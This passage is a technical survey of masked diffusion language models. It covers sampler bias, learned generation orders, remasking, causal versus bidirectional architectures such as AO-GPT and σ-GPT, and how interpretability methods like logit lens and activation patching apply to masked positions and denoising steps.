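### When confidence changes the distribution

For open-ended text, it matters whether the sampler chooses the position before or after drawing a token. Kim and colleagues' rules choose the position first, using only the network's probabilities. If the conditionals are exact, each text can then be produced by only one sequence of fills, and the chain rule gives it the correct probability.

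Other samplers draw a candidate token for every mask and keep only the candidate with the highest probability. This favours probable tokens even if the network is perfect. In the version of the toy language where "cold tea" has probability 0.3 and "cold juice" 0.2, "hot" and "cold" initially have probability 0.5 each, "tea" has 0.7 and "juice" has 0.3. If the sampler draws "tea", it keeps that word. If it draws "juice", the candidate for the first word has a higher probability, so the sampler discards "juice" and later draws the second word again.

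| Text | True probability | Position chosen first | Candidates drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| hot juice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| cold tea | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| cold juice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

"Tea" now appears in 91% of texts instead of 70%, even though the sampler fills one token at a time from exact conditionals. LLaDA and iLLaDA use a sampler of this general kind, called "low-confidence remasking". The bias appears when tokens are drawn at random. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, it generates only one text for each prompt, so there is no distribution to distort. Whether samples follow the distribution that the network learned therefore depends on how the code ranks positions, as well as on how many tokens it fills per step.

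### Learning the order in training

A fixed rule such as the largest margin may not suit every dataset, so several groups have tried to learn the order. The simplest approach changes the masking process. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models*, Garg, Kohli and Sarawagi (2025) give each position its own noise schedule. They prove that the diffusion loss then equals an average of autoregressive losses over orders, with each order weighted by the probability that the masking times produce it.

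In their experiments, position i has been masked by time t with probability $t^{w_i}$, so a larger $w_i$ means later masking and earlier generation. With two positions, the first is generated before the second with probability $w_1/(w_1 + w_2)$. The faulty network from the discussion of scoring had a loss on "hot tea" of 0.916 nats in reading order and 1.609 in reverse. With equal schedules, the average loss is 1.263. With $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$, reading order gets a weight of 0.75 and the average falls to 1.089. Training can therefore lower the loss by changing the schedules as well as the network, but only if the positions don't all share one schedule.

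So far, the practical benefit is small. Garg and colleagues tested learned schedules only on tabular data, with networks of about 86,000 parameters. The schedules lowered the validation loss on four of six datasets but didn't significantly improve the quality of the generated data. The researchers suspect that learned schedules made the training loss noisier. Their method also learns a single distribution over orders for the whole dataset, so it can't adapt the order to the content of a text.

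*Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (Hong, Lee and Ye, 2026) allows the order to depend on content. Its order-expressive masked diffusion model (OeMDM) gives each position a rate at which its mask turns into a token. Equal rates give ordinary masked diffusion, and suitable schedules can approximate a left-to-right model or block diffusion as closely as desired.

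Their trained model, LoMDM, has two small networks that set these rates. One sees the complete text and determines where masking starts, and the other sees only the partly masked text and determines where generation continues. The second must imitate the first without knowing the hidden tokens. If A is the rate from the complete text and Â the rate from the masked text, the loss at each masked position is

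$$-A \log q(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens}) \;+\; A \log\frac{A}{\hat A} - (A - \hat A).$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss, weighted by the rate. The rest is zero when the two rates agree and positive otherwise. This penalty stops the model from choosing an order that would be easy only for someone who already knew the text.

LoMDM reached a perplexity of 20.4 on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Sahoo and colleagues' plain masked diffusion model scored 23.2, block diffusion with blocks of four scored 20.7, and a left-to-right transformer scored 17.5. Learning the order closed nearly half the gap between plain masked diffusion and the left-to-right transformer. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the true gap to the transformer may be smaller.

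The learned order also matters during generation. With 1,024 steps, LoMDM's generative perplexity was 38.87, but it rose to 44.42 when Hong and colleagues kept the training the same and turned off the learned order only for sampling. The plain model scored 42.56. Text with little variety can also score well on this metric, as the 32-bit error showed, so the test perplexities are stronger evidence. The learned rates correlated with the network's accuracy, which suggests that LoMDM learned to fill easy positions first.

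Theorem 1 doesn't cover LoMDM, because the pattern of masks depends on the hidden words, as it does in the generalised version of MD4. LoMDM's loss is still a valid bound.

Another option is to leave the masking process unchanged and train a small network to choose positions. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) adds such a network to a pretrained model or trains the two together. It improved on fixed rules for Sudoku, logical satisfiability problems and protein generation, which are again tasks without a natural reading order. It also kept more of its accuracy when the sampler used fewer steps.

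### How far models depart from reading order

Zhong and colleagues measured the order that LLaDA2-flash follows when it chooses freely within blocks. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs filled in reading order} - \text{pairs filled in reverse}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A left-to-right model has τ = 1. If a sampler fills four tokens in the order first, third, second, fourth, five of the six pairs are in reading order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

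Within blocks, τ was above 0.8 on mathematics, reasoning and code. Without ties, a value of 0.8 means 90% of pairs are in reading order. τ was lower on language understanding and tool-use tasks. It also dropped in the last block of an answer, where the model tended to place the end-of-text token first and then fill the space before it. On Sudoku, masked models tended to fill the easier blanks first.

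Masked diffusion models can write in any order, but on many ordinary tasks this model writes mostly from left to right. Its most confident predictions follow that order, perhaps partly because it was trained in blocks. The LLaDA2.0 family also started from left-to-right models, so the result may not hold for models trained from scratch, such as the original LLaDA.

The study's measure of order, τ, doesn't fully separate order from parallelism, although it is meant to. Two tokens filled in the same step count as neither in order nor reversed, so parallel unmasking lowers τ. A block of 32 tokens filled from left to right, four at a time, has τ = 0.90. Filled sixteen at a time, it has τ = 0.52. The study finds that outputs stuck in repetition fill five to seven times as many tokens per step as usual and have a τ near zero, but some of that low τ comes from ties rather than an unusual order.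 Computing τ only over pairs filled at different steps would avoid the problem.

### When a free order hurts reasoning

An unmasking order that works well when a model samples one answer may work badly when it samples many. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared confidence-based order with strict left-to-right order in the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream and in a later model, LLaDA 1.5. They measured Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The models generated answers of up to 256 tokens in 256 steps, so parallel unmasking wasn't a factor.

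With one sample per problem, confidence-based order was competitive with reading order and often better. With more samples, reading order did better. With 1,024 samples per problem on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only in reading order and 0.6% only in confidence-based order. Pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples, also fell steadily as larger blocks gave the sampler more freedom to choose the order.

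Ni and colleagues attribute this to how the confidence-based sampler handles words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since", where an argument can continue in several directions. The sampler often skips these words and writes what follows first. When it returns to them, the later text has already determined the choice, and the entropy of the network's prediction is much lower than when the words are generated in reading order. They argue that skipping these choices leads the sampler to explore fewer lines of reasoning.

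Lower entropy at these words can't fully explain the loss of solutions. With exact conditionals, total entropy is the same in every order, so a drop at some words is offset by a rise at others, and the complete texts are just as varied. Ni and colleagues found that average entropy across all tokens was similar in both orders. The loss must therefore involve errors in the network's predictions or a bias in the sampler.

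The sampler is a plausible cause. Ni and colleagues drew tokens randomly at a temperature of 0.6, using LLaDA-style low-confidence remasking. If their code drew candidate tokens before ranking positions, it would have favoured common continuations, as in the "tea" example. Single answers would then be about as good or better, but repeated samples would be more alike. Repeating the comparison with a rule that picks positions before drawing tokens would show how much of the effect comes from the order itself.

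This finding matters for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the sampler produces it. Most such methods for diffusion models generate answers in confidence-based order, but their training formula usually relies on a bound for the random-order model. Ni and colleagues instead had LLaDA write in reading order during this stage, so that they could compute the exact probability of each answer. They trained it with GRPO, a standard method that reinforces answers scoring above the average of their group. The model reached 89.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and could still use parallel unmasking afterwards. But this training directly optimises only the reading-order predictions, so predictions in other orders may not remain accurate.

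These results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' Sudoku results. A Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, and a wrong early guess usually makes it unreachable, so filling the safest cells first helps. A programming task may have many solutions, and a sampler that always starts with the safest tokens may keep producing the same few.

### Remasking

In ordinary masked diffusion, an error such as "She sell" is permanent, but remasking lets the sampler correct it. ReMDM, a method from Wang and colleagues, adds remasking to an existing model without further training.

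At each step, ReMDM masks each visible token with probability σ. To keep the expected number of masks on schedule, it fills the existing masks with a higher probability. Suppose half of the tokens are visible and the next step should bring this to 60%. A standard sampler fills each mask with probability 0.2. With σ = 0.1, ReMDM masks a tenth of the visible tokens, which leaves 45% of all tokens visible, and fills each existing mask with probability 0.3, which adds 15%. The network's input therefore contains roughly as many masks at each stage as it would without remasking.

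In the toy language, redrawing a word repairs the errors from parallel unmasking. When a perfect network fills both words at once, it produces the rare texts half the time. But the second word on its own still has the right distribution, with "tea" and "juice" at 0.5 each. If the sampler then masks the first word and draws it again given the second, "hot tea" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other three texts also have the correct probabilities. One redraw is enough here because there are only two words, but a longer text may need many.

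Wang and colleagues report that, as the number of steps grows, ReMDM's text approaches the quality of text from a left-to-right model with the same architecture. With few steps, ReMDM loses less quality than other samplers. They also describe variants that more often mask the tokens the model is least confident in, or that write a full draft and then use extra steps to revise it.

When a sampler can remask words, the generation record is no longer a single chain-rule factorisation. Suppose the sampler writes "hot", then "juice", which has probability 0.2 given "hot". It then masks "hot" and replaces it with "cold", which has probability 0.8 given "juice". Multiplying the probabilities of the two surviving words gives 0.16, but the true probability of "cold juice" is 0.4. The product is not a valid joint probability because the sampler drew "juice" given "hot", which has since been replaced.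 Finding the probability that this sampler writes "cold juice" would require adding up the probabilities of every sequence of fills and remasks that ends with it.

One can still score the finished text in any fixed order, but this gives its probability under a different sampler. ReMDM has its own bound on the log probability, which is looser than the ordinary one. The distribution of its output can also depend on how it picks tokens to remask. If the choice ignores the tokens' content and the conditionals are exact, masking and redrawing a token leaves a correct distribution unchanged. But measurements show that the model's conditionals contradict each other, so the output distribution depends on which positions the sampler redraws and how often. Remasking low-confidence tokens adds a further bias, because it replaces rare but correct words more often than common ones.

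Some later methods train the network to make corrections. *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference* (2026) compares its approach with ReMDM and with ProSeCo, which requires special training. For networks trained to make corrections, it runs ReMDM with the most probable token at each position instead of a random draw, because this performs best. This is reasonable when the goal is one good answer, but the output is no longer a sample from the distribution that any-order training was meant to learn. Zhong and colleagues also favour editing, and argue on theoretical grounds that a fast parallel draft followed by parallel corrections could recover much of the lost accuracy. Their experimental support is preliminary and comes from a 16-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.

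## Separating generation order from network architecture

Changing the sampler changes the order in which a model generates text without changing its network. A different network can also use the same order. LLaDA and most of the other diffusion models in this field are transformers, even though they don't generate text from left to right.

A language model's designer must choose which generation orders to train on and what kind of network computes the predictions. For a transformer, the choice of network includes the attention pattern.

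### A real model for each combination

The main alternative to the transformer is the state-space network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In simplified form, the summary at position i is

$$h_i = A\,h_{i-1} + B\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input at that position. Mamba, a well-known network of this type, adjusts the update to the input. A left-to-right model needs only this forward pass. Masked diffusion also needs the tokens to the right of a gap, so Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuMamba*, run a second pass from right to left and add the two summaries at each position.

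| Network | Left-to-right | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with causal attention | GPT-2 | AO-GPT |
| Transformer with bidirectional attention | ENTP | LLaDA |
| State-space network | Mamba | Caduceus with masked diffusion (DNA), DiffuMamba (text) |

ENTP is the least familiar combination. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* cites it as evidence that full attention may have advantages even when a model generates text sequentially.

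The DNA model came before the text model. *Caduceus* (2024) describes a stack of bidirectional Mamba blocks that learns to recover hidden bases, much as BERT recovers hidden words. Sahoo and colleagues fine-tuned this network on the human genome with the masked diffusion loss. The fine-tuned model's perplexity was at most 3.199, compared with 3.067 for a left-to-right Mamba of nearly the same size. Guessing evenly among the four bases would give 4, so both models learned only a little, the left-to-right one somewhat more. The gap could come from differences in training order, network direction or training history.

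Singh and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained a transformer, a bidirectional Mamba network and a hybrid in which one layer in five uses attention, all with the same text, masks and loss. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average perplexity on seven datasets was 55.4 for the transformer, 55.1 for Mamba and 51.2 for the hybrid. At half a billion, the figures were 61.3, 66.0 and 60.1. (The paper also has results for 240 million parameters, but Mamba's Penn Treebank score there is 99.04, exactly the same as at 1.3 billion, which looks like a copying error.) Mamba's results show that masked diffusion doesn't depend on attention, although the Mamba network has up to 1.3 times as many parameters as the transformer.

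### Telling a causal network which position comes next

Masked diffusion doesn't depend on bidirectional attention either. A causal transformer can predict tokens in any order if it also takes the position of the token to predict as an input. A left-to-right network doesn't need this input because it always predicts the next position, whereas in a random order the next token could belong anywhere.

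Suppose a network for the toy language has to predict the first token of a random order without knowing that token's position. Its best prediction gives "hot", "cold", "tea" and "juice" a probability of 0.25 each. Its loss on "hot tea" is then 1.386 + 0.223 = 1.609 nats, instead of 0.916. A bidirectional network avoids this problem because it makes each prediction at the masked position.

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) separated generation order from architecture in a transformer meant to learn better representations than BERT's. It keeps the text in reading order and uses the attention mask to control which tokens each position can draw on. To predict a token, the network must have access to the token's position but not the token itself, yet it needs both when that position serves as context for later predictions. XLNet therefore keeps two vectors for each position, one that contains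 the token and another that contains only the position and information from tokens earlier in the generation order. The network uses the second vector to make predictions.

XLNet isn't a full any-order model. Training on whole orders converged slowly, so Yang and colleagues scored only the last tokens in each order, which have the most context. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* puts the share of scored tokens at about one sixth. As with BERT, the network therefore gets almost no training in starting a text.

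Pannatier, Courdier and Fleuret (2024), in *σ-GPTs*, use a simpler method with an otherwise ordinary GPT. They shuffle the tokens themselves and attach two positions to each one: its own and that of the token to predict next. To write "hot tea" in reverse, the network first receives a start symbol with target position 2. It then receives "tea" with its own position, 2, and target position 1.

Because σ-GPT changes the order without changing the network, it allows a direct test of the effect of order. On OpenWebText, a 345-million-parameter network reached a reading-order perplexity of 18.14 after left-to-right training but only 30.43 after random-order training. Longer training and larger models didn't close the gap. A curriculum that started with half the sequences in reading order and ended with all of them in random order lowered the perplexity to 18.64. However, Pannatier and colleagues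 report the lowest perplexity during training, which for the curriculum may have occurred while many sequences were still in reading order. They also trained each text model only once.

AO-GPT, the final model in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, builds on σ-GPT. It supplies the target position to every layer and uses it to adjust the normalisation step that rescales the network's internal values. The researchers suspected that a position label at the input alone was too weak to convey how the positions differ. In "She put the _ in the _", for example, the first blank needs a movable object and the second a container. Adding the label again at each layer helped only early in training, while adjusting the normalisation helped throughout.

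### Twelve conditionals or fifteen

A bidirectional network receives the visible tokens as a set with positions. A causal network receives them as a sequence, so its prediction can also depend on the order in which they arrived. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* counts the difference in its Finding 4. (The preprint numbers the findings in this part of the paper 4 to 7, and the published version numbers them 5 to 8.) For a text of three tokens, the counts are:

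| Visible tokens | Bidirectional network | Causal network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One | 6 | 6 |
| Two | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **12** | **15** |

With two tokens visible, there are three possible targets. The bidirectional network has one prediction for each, but the causal network has two, because the visible tokens can arrive in either order. For n tokens, the totals are

$$n\,2^{n-1} \quad \text{and} \quad n!\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{i!} \approx e\,n!.$$

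The difference grows quickly with the number of tokens. For ten tokens, the bidirectional network has 5,120 conditionals and the causal one has about 9.9 million. The toy language has too few words to show the difference, since both counts are four.

The additional conditionals contain no new information about language. The probability of a hidden word given two visible ones does not depend on which of the two came first, so a perfect causal network would assign the same probability for either order. A real one may assign different probabilities, which adds another source of inconsistency to the conflicts between conditionals that bidirectional networks already have.

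Ou and colleagues' proof that the diffusion loss equals the any-order loss assumes that predictions depend only on the visible tokens. It needs a small extension for a causal network, whose predictions can also depend on the order of those tokens. The random masking times provide an order, with the last token to be masked coming first. If the network receives the visible tokens in that order, the two losses are again equal.

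### The perplexity gap

AO-GPT has higher perplexity than the bidirectional models (Finding 5). To test whether context order was responsible, the researchers shuffled the visible tokens several times for each prediction, kept every token's position label, and averaged the resulting probabilities. These are the any-order perplexities for the medium-sized models, all with about 350 million parameters:

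| Dataset | RADD (bidirectional) | AO-GPT, one context order | AO-GPT, 8 orders | AO-GPT, 64 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 41.96 | 49.79 | 45.08 | 44.31 |
| WikiText2 | 29.96 | 33.73 | 30.63 | 30.16 |
| Penn Treebank | 79.06 | 101.01 | 87.74 | 85.75 |
| WikiText-103 | 28.51 | 32.38 | 29.46 | 28.98 |
| One Billion Words | 57.07 | 65.90 | 59.11 | 58.18 |

Averaging over 64 orders closes 67% to 94% of AO-GPT's gap to RADD, measured in nats per token. AO-GPT then does better than SEDD, the other bidirectional model, on every dataset except LAMBADA. Most of the improvement comes from the first eight orders.

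The researchers conclude that sensitivity to context order is the dominant reason for the gap. But averaging predictions over context orders was guaranteed to bring some improvement. Suppose a network gives the right word a probability of 0.8 with one context order and 0.5 with the other. Its average loss is 0.458 nats, but the loss of the averaged probability, 0.65, is only 0.431. By Jensen's inequality, averaging also lowers the loss, on average, for any other network whose predictions vary with context order. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative, because it measures how much the predictions vary.

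The paper's smaller models fit the conclusion less well. At about 125 million parameters, averaging over 64 orders closes only about 40% to 75% of the gap to RADD. On WikiText-103, it lowers perplexity from 45.44 to 41.51, compared with 35.90 for RADD. Context order is clearly part of the problem at both sizes, but something else accounts for much of the gap in the small models.

Averaging is useful as a diagnosis and too expensive as a remedy, because every single prediction takes 64 evaluations.

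### Caching past computation

Causal attention partly makes up for this by being faster. In each layer, a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which other positions use when they attend to it. Under causal attention, a token never attends to tokens generated after it, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The program can store them in a key-value cache and process only the new token.

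With bidirectional attention, each new token can change the internal values at every position, so an exact computation has to recompute them all. Some faster samplers reuse old values, which makes their results approximate. Block diffusion can cache finished blocks exactly if their tokens don't attend to later blocks.

In state-space networks, as in transformers, exact caching depends on the direction in which information flows. A left-to-right Mamba only has to carry its running summary forward. In a bidirectional Mamba, a new token changes the backward summary at every position to its left.

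A causal network can also score a sequence in a given order with one run, whereas a masked bidirectional network needs one run per token. In training, the causal network learns from nearly every token in each run, compared with about half on average for the bidirectional network.

Generating n tokens takes total computation proportional to n² with a bidirectional network and to n with a causal network that uses a cache (Finding 6). This estimate counts the positions the network processes and assumes that the text is short relative to the network's width. To generate 1,024 tokens one at a time, a bidirectional network processes over a million positions, while a causal one with a cache processes about a thousand.

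AO-GPT was about 25 times faster than SEDD with sequences of 1,024 tokens in batches of 32 (Finding 7). This speedup is much smaller than expected from the count, probably because a graphics processor handles many positions at once. Caching is only one of its two causes. The other is that AO-GPT's sampler chooses at random which masks to fill before it computes any predictions, then runs the network only for those positions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the attention pattern.

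The price is worse text. The researchers measured generative perplexity with a larger GPT-2 and used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid the sampling error that Zheng and colleagues had found. "Top-p 0.95" means that the sampler draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability:

| Sampling, with 1,024 steps | AO-GPT | SEDD |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified probabilities | 136.4 | 81.7 |
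| Temperature 0.9, top-p 0.95 | 27.0 | 19.3 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

The paper describes the two as comparable with "appropriate annealing", which refers to the last row. I find this unconvincing because repetitive text can also score well on this metric. A score near 5 needs to be read alongside a measure of variety, which the comparison doesn't include.

SEDD can also save time by taking fewer steps. With 64 steps instead of 1,024, it runs the network one-sixteenth as often and has a generative perplexity of 121.6 with unmodified probabilities, still better than AO-GPT's 136.4 with all 1,024 steps. AO-GPT's practical speed advantage at equal quality is therefore well below 25-fold, at least at this size.

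### A second causal design

In *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models*, Karami and Ghodsi (2026) base a causal network, ARMD, on the masking process. They sort the tokens from last masked to first masked and group tokens masked in the same step into a block. Each block depends only on the blocks before it, so one run of the network computes every prediction in the diffusion loss.

Like XLNet, ARMD keeps two vectors per position in its lower layers, one that encodes the token at that position and one that doesn't. The second starts as a weighted sum of the tokens in earlier blocks, with weights that depend on their positions. The design needs no mask symbols and supports a key-value cache.

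The order of tokens within a block doesn't affect the predictions, but the order of the blocks can, because each token's stored vectors depend on what came before it. Like AO-GPT, ARMD is therefore sensitive to context order whenever tokens are added in separate steps.

ARMD is much less of an any-order model, however. On OpenWebText, training begins entirely in reading order and later shuffles at most 32 of the 1,024 tokens. This nearly fixed order probably explains much of its good perplexity. On One Billion Words, where training shuffled at most eight tokens, ARMD reached a perplexity of 22.36, compared with 22.83 for a left-to-right transformer and 31.78 for Sahoo and colleagues' masked diffusion model. A causal network trained almost entirely in reading order ought to score like a left-to-right model, though Karami and Ghodsi present the result as a success for their architecture.

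The parallel sampler splits the text into equal streams, writes the first token of each stream one at a time, and then adds one token to every stream at each step. For eight tokens in two streams, it writes position 1, then 5, then 2 and 6 together, then 3 and 7, then 4 and 8. Tokens written in the same step are always far apart, so they usually depend less on each other than neighboring tokens do.

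After 80,000 steps of fine-tuning on such orders, generative perplexity was 36.5 when generating one token at a time, 37.8 for two and 39.4 for four, with almost the same entropy. The time per text fell from 3.51 seconds to 0.93. With only 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the perplexity for four tokens at a time was 47.8. A causal network can generate in parallel with little loss of quality if it has been trained sufficiently on the particular order.

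### What to attribute to order and what to attention

A finding is due to the generation order if it appears when only the training order changes, and to the attention pattern if it appears when only the attention changes, though some findings depend on neither.

| Finding | Attribute it to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading order is easier to learn than random orders | Order | The gap appears with one causal network and two training orders |
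| The model can fill a gap from the text after it | Order | σ-GPT does this with causal attention |
| The same visible tokens give different predictions if they arrive in a different order | Attention pattern | A bidirectional network receives them without an order |
| The model can reuse past computation exactly | Attention pattern | Earlier values must not depend on later tokens |
| One run scores a whole text in a given order | Attention pattern | Causal attention hides each token from its own prediction |
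| Parallel unmasking produces words that don't fit together | Neither | Independent draws lose the dependence even with perfect conditionals |
| Confidence ranking or 32-bit arithmetic makes text less varied | Neither | The bias comes from the sampler |
| Cost per token rises steeply on long texts | Neither | With the same masked diffusion loss, Mamba was up to 8.2 times as fast as a transformer |

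AO-GPT's perplexity gap belongs mostly to the attention pattern in the medium-sized models, but its cause in the small ones is less clear.

GPT-2 and LLaDA differ in generation order, architecture, size and training data, so comparing them can't show whether order or architecture causes a given difference. Comparisons of internal circuits need matched models for the same reason. AO-GPT makes it possible to separate order from architecture, because it has the same attention pattern as GPT-2 and mostly the same training orders as LLaDA. But the largest version has only about 350 million parameters, so separating the two in models of LLaDA's size still requires extrapolation.

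## Adapting interpretability methods to masked positions and denoising steps

A fair comparison of internals requires more than matched models, because one network computes different things on different masked versions of the same text. An analyst studying how a left-to-right model predicts a token supplies the preceding text and looks at the last position. A masked diffusion model has no default choice of visible tokens or position. In the toy language, a perfect network gives "hot" a probability of 0.5 when both words are masked and 0.8 when "tea" is visible, so two correct analyses of the first position can disagree if they use different masks.

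### Fixing the masks, the step and the average

The analyst must choose which positions to mask, which denoising step to study and how to combine results from several steps. Each step runs the network again on a new input. The inputs can come from random masking, as in training, or from generation, and the two can produce quite different mask patterns. For example, LLaDA2-flash fills its blocks mostly from left to right, so during generation the masks are mainly at the end of a block.

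Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, show how much the choice of step matters. They tracked internal features linked to a text's topic, sentiment and style during generation. In the deepest layer they studied in MDLM, a small model by Sahoo and colleagues, the topic features reached half of their total growth after 2% of the steps and the sentiment features after 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps. Looking only at the halfway point would suggest that the topic was already settled in MDLM but had not begun to form in Dream.

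Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream's late growth comes from its origin as a left-to-right model. But features for a topic may also become more active because more words about that topic are visible. Plotting the growth against the number of revealed tokens, as well as the step, would help separate these explanations.

Averaging over steps hides such differences. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that more than 70% of the important components stayed the same between steps in Dream and DiffuLLaMA. Most of the variation was in the connections between components. An average is therefore safer for identifying important components than for tracing how they are connected.

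### Logit lens

A transformer multiplies the final vector at a position by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest at that layer.

In LLaDA, the vector at a masked position predicts the token at that same position, whereas in a left-to-right model, the vector at each position predicts the next token. Models converted from left-to-right ones may keep the old offset, so the analyst has to check which vector produces which prediction. The lens also returns tokens at visible positions, but these need more caution because the masked diffusion loss has no term for predictions there.

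Kong and colleagues apply the lens to single components, such as one attention head, and label each reading with its component c, position t and step s:

$$z^{(c,t,s)} = W_U^{\top} h^{(c,t,s)}$$

Here h is the component's output and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The readings are followed across positions in a left-to-right model and across steps at a fixed position in a diffusion model.

Differences between steps are easy to misread because the input can change too. If the reading for "hot" rises from 0.5 to 0.8 between two steps, the rise may come from the sampler revealing "tea" rather than from further computation on the same input. To see how a prediction develops inside the network, we need to hold the input fixed and compare layers.

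The choice of measure also affects whether Dream's components look more specialised than those of Qwen2.5, the model Dream came from. In one test, a model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary". Personal names made up 13.2% of the tokens that the important components favoured most in Dream and 7.9% in Qwen2.5, so Dream's components look more specialised by this count. But when a name did appear, Qwen2.5's components typically favoured it far more strongly, by 0.90 to 0.31 on Kong and colleagues' measure, which makes Dream's look less specialised. Neither measure shows that a component causes the prediction.

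### Activation patching with identical masks

Activation patching tests whether an internal vector causally affects the output. The analyst runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one with a different correct answer, copies one internal vector from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how far the output moves towards the clean answer.

Here is a complete set-up for the sentence about John and Mary, with a blank for the mask:

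| | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text | John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to ____ | John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a toy to ____ |
| Masked positions | Final name only | Final name only |
| Denoising steps | One | One |
| Correct answer | Mary | John |

Both names must be single tokens, so that every word keeps its position. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the mask. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. We rerun the corrupted prompt, but replace the output of one attention head at the masked position with its output from the clean run. If the score rises to 1.5, the patch has restored (1.5 + 3)/6, or 75%, of the difference. Repeating this for every head, layer and position shows where information about the giver affects the answer.

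The map looks different under bidirectional attention. In a causal model, all the vectors before the changed word are identical in the two runs, so patching them has no effect. In a bidirectional model, the change can reach every position after one layer of attention, including the earlier mentions of John and Mary. An effect at an early position may therefore come from information that attention moved back from the changed word.

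Kong and colleagues also change only visible content. For each diffusion model, the clean and corrupted inputs share the same target positions, masks, denoising schedule and method of combining steps. In a task about comparing years, they change the reference year within the same century, for example from 1352 to 1301. In Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, they raise the target by one and shuffle the source numbers, keeping only solvable problems whose answers have the same length. When the model must fill a gap in a sentence, they replace the part of the context that determines the missing phrase.

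With longer answers, a sampler that picks positions by confidence may fill different positions first in the clean and corrupted runs. Their masks then no longer match, so the analyst must fix the order in advance. The two runs may also fill in different words at earlier steps, which changes the visible content in a way the analyst didn't choose. One way to avoid this is to give both runs the same partly filled answer at each step, patch each step separately and average the results.

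Testing every connection in a large network this way takes too many runs, so Kong and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients and keep the 1,000 connections with the largest scores. The overlap between the connections found in a diffusion model and in its left-to-right parent depends on the corruption. It was 0.390 with a harder version that swaps the two names in the sentence, and 0.193 or lower with the standard version. A claim that two models share a mechanism should therefore hold for more than one corruption.

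### Why a mask is a bad corruption

Masking the second "John" to corrupt the prompt removes the name, but it also adds a position for the network to predict and raises the number of masks, which acts as an implicit timestep. A patch may therefore restore the clean answer by reversing any of these changes.

Masking a token also tests something different from replacing it, because masking removes information while replacement changes it. In the toy language, replacing "tea" with "juice" lowers the probability of "hot" from 0.8 to 0.2, while masking "tea" lowers it only to 0.5.

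*Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri et al., 2026) shows that extra masks can change predictions even when no visible word changes. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions whose rule had to be inferred from examples, such as picking the adjective from three words. Each prompt contained 10 relevant examples mixed with 40 that followed a different rule. They appended extra masks after the single-token answer, ran the network once and scored only the answer.

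| Appended to the prompt | Largest drop, LLaDA base | Largest drop, LLaDA instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 23 points | 27 points |
| Dots | 3 points | 10 points |

The comparison with dots shows that input length and repetition explain only part of the drop. Dream was more robust. About 20 extra masks lowered the base version's score by 6 points and the instruction-tuned version's by 8, and dots had a largely similar effect.

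The drop in accuracy is mostly an error in what the network has learned. Even a perfect network might respond to appended masks, because they indicate that the text continues, but the length of the continuation should hardly affect which of three words is an adjective. Two further results support this conclusion. Filling in the extra masks over 40 steps recovered most of the lost accuracy, as did about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning with a loss that penalises the network for changing its predictions when only the number of masks changes. Ordinary cross-entropy training on texts with different numbers of masks didn't have a similar effect.

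Gradients are less reliable. Piskorz and colleagues measured how sensitive the answer was to each input token. In LLaDA's base version, the average sensitivity was 0.234 for the extra masks and 0.005 for the other tokens. In Dream's, it was 0.282 and 0.005, even though Dream's accuracy fell much less. A large gradient shows that small changes to a mask's vector would affect the output, but it doesn't show that the mask is doing harm.

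Researchers who still use masks as a corruption need a control with the same number of masks. In the example, they could mask the second "John" in one prompt and "store" in the other. A difference between the two results couldn't come from the number of masks, but it could still come from their positions.

### Attention analysis and floating anchors

Attention weights show how much each position draws on each other position. In many left-to-right models, a large share of the attention goes to the first token whatever the text contains, a pattern known as an attention sink. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, looked for sinks in LLaDA and Dream. For each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads and computed the attention that position j receives:

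$$A_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{i \to j}$$

A position counts as an anchor if its $A_j$ exceeds the average of the others by a set threshold. The sum of $A_j$ over the anchors is the share of attention they receive.

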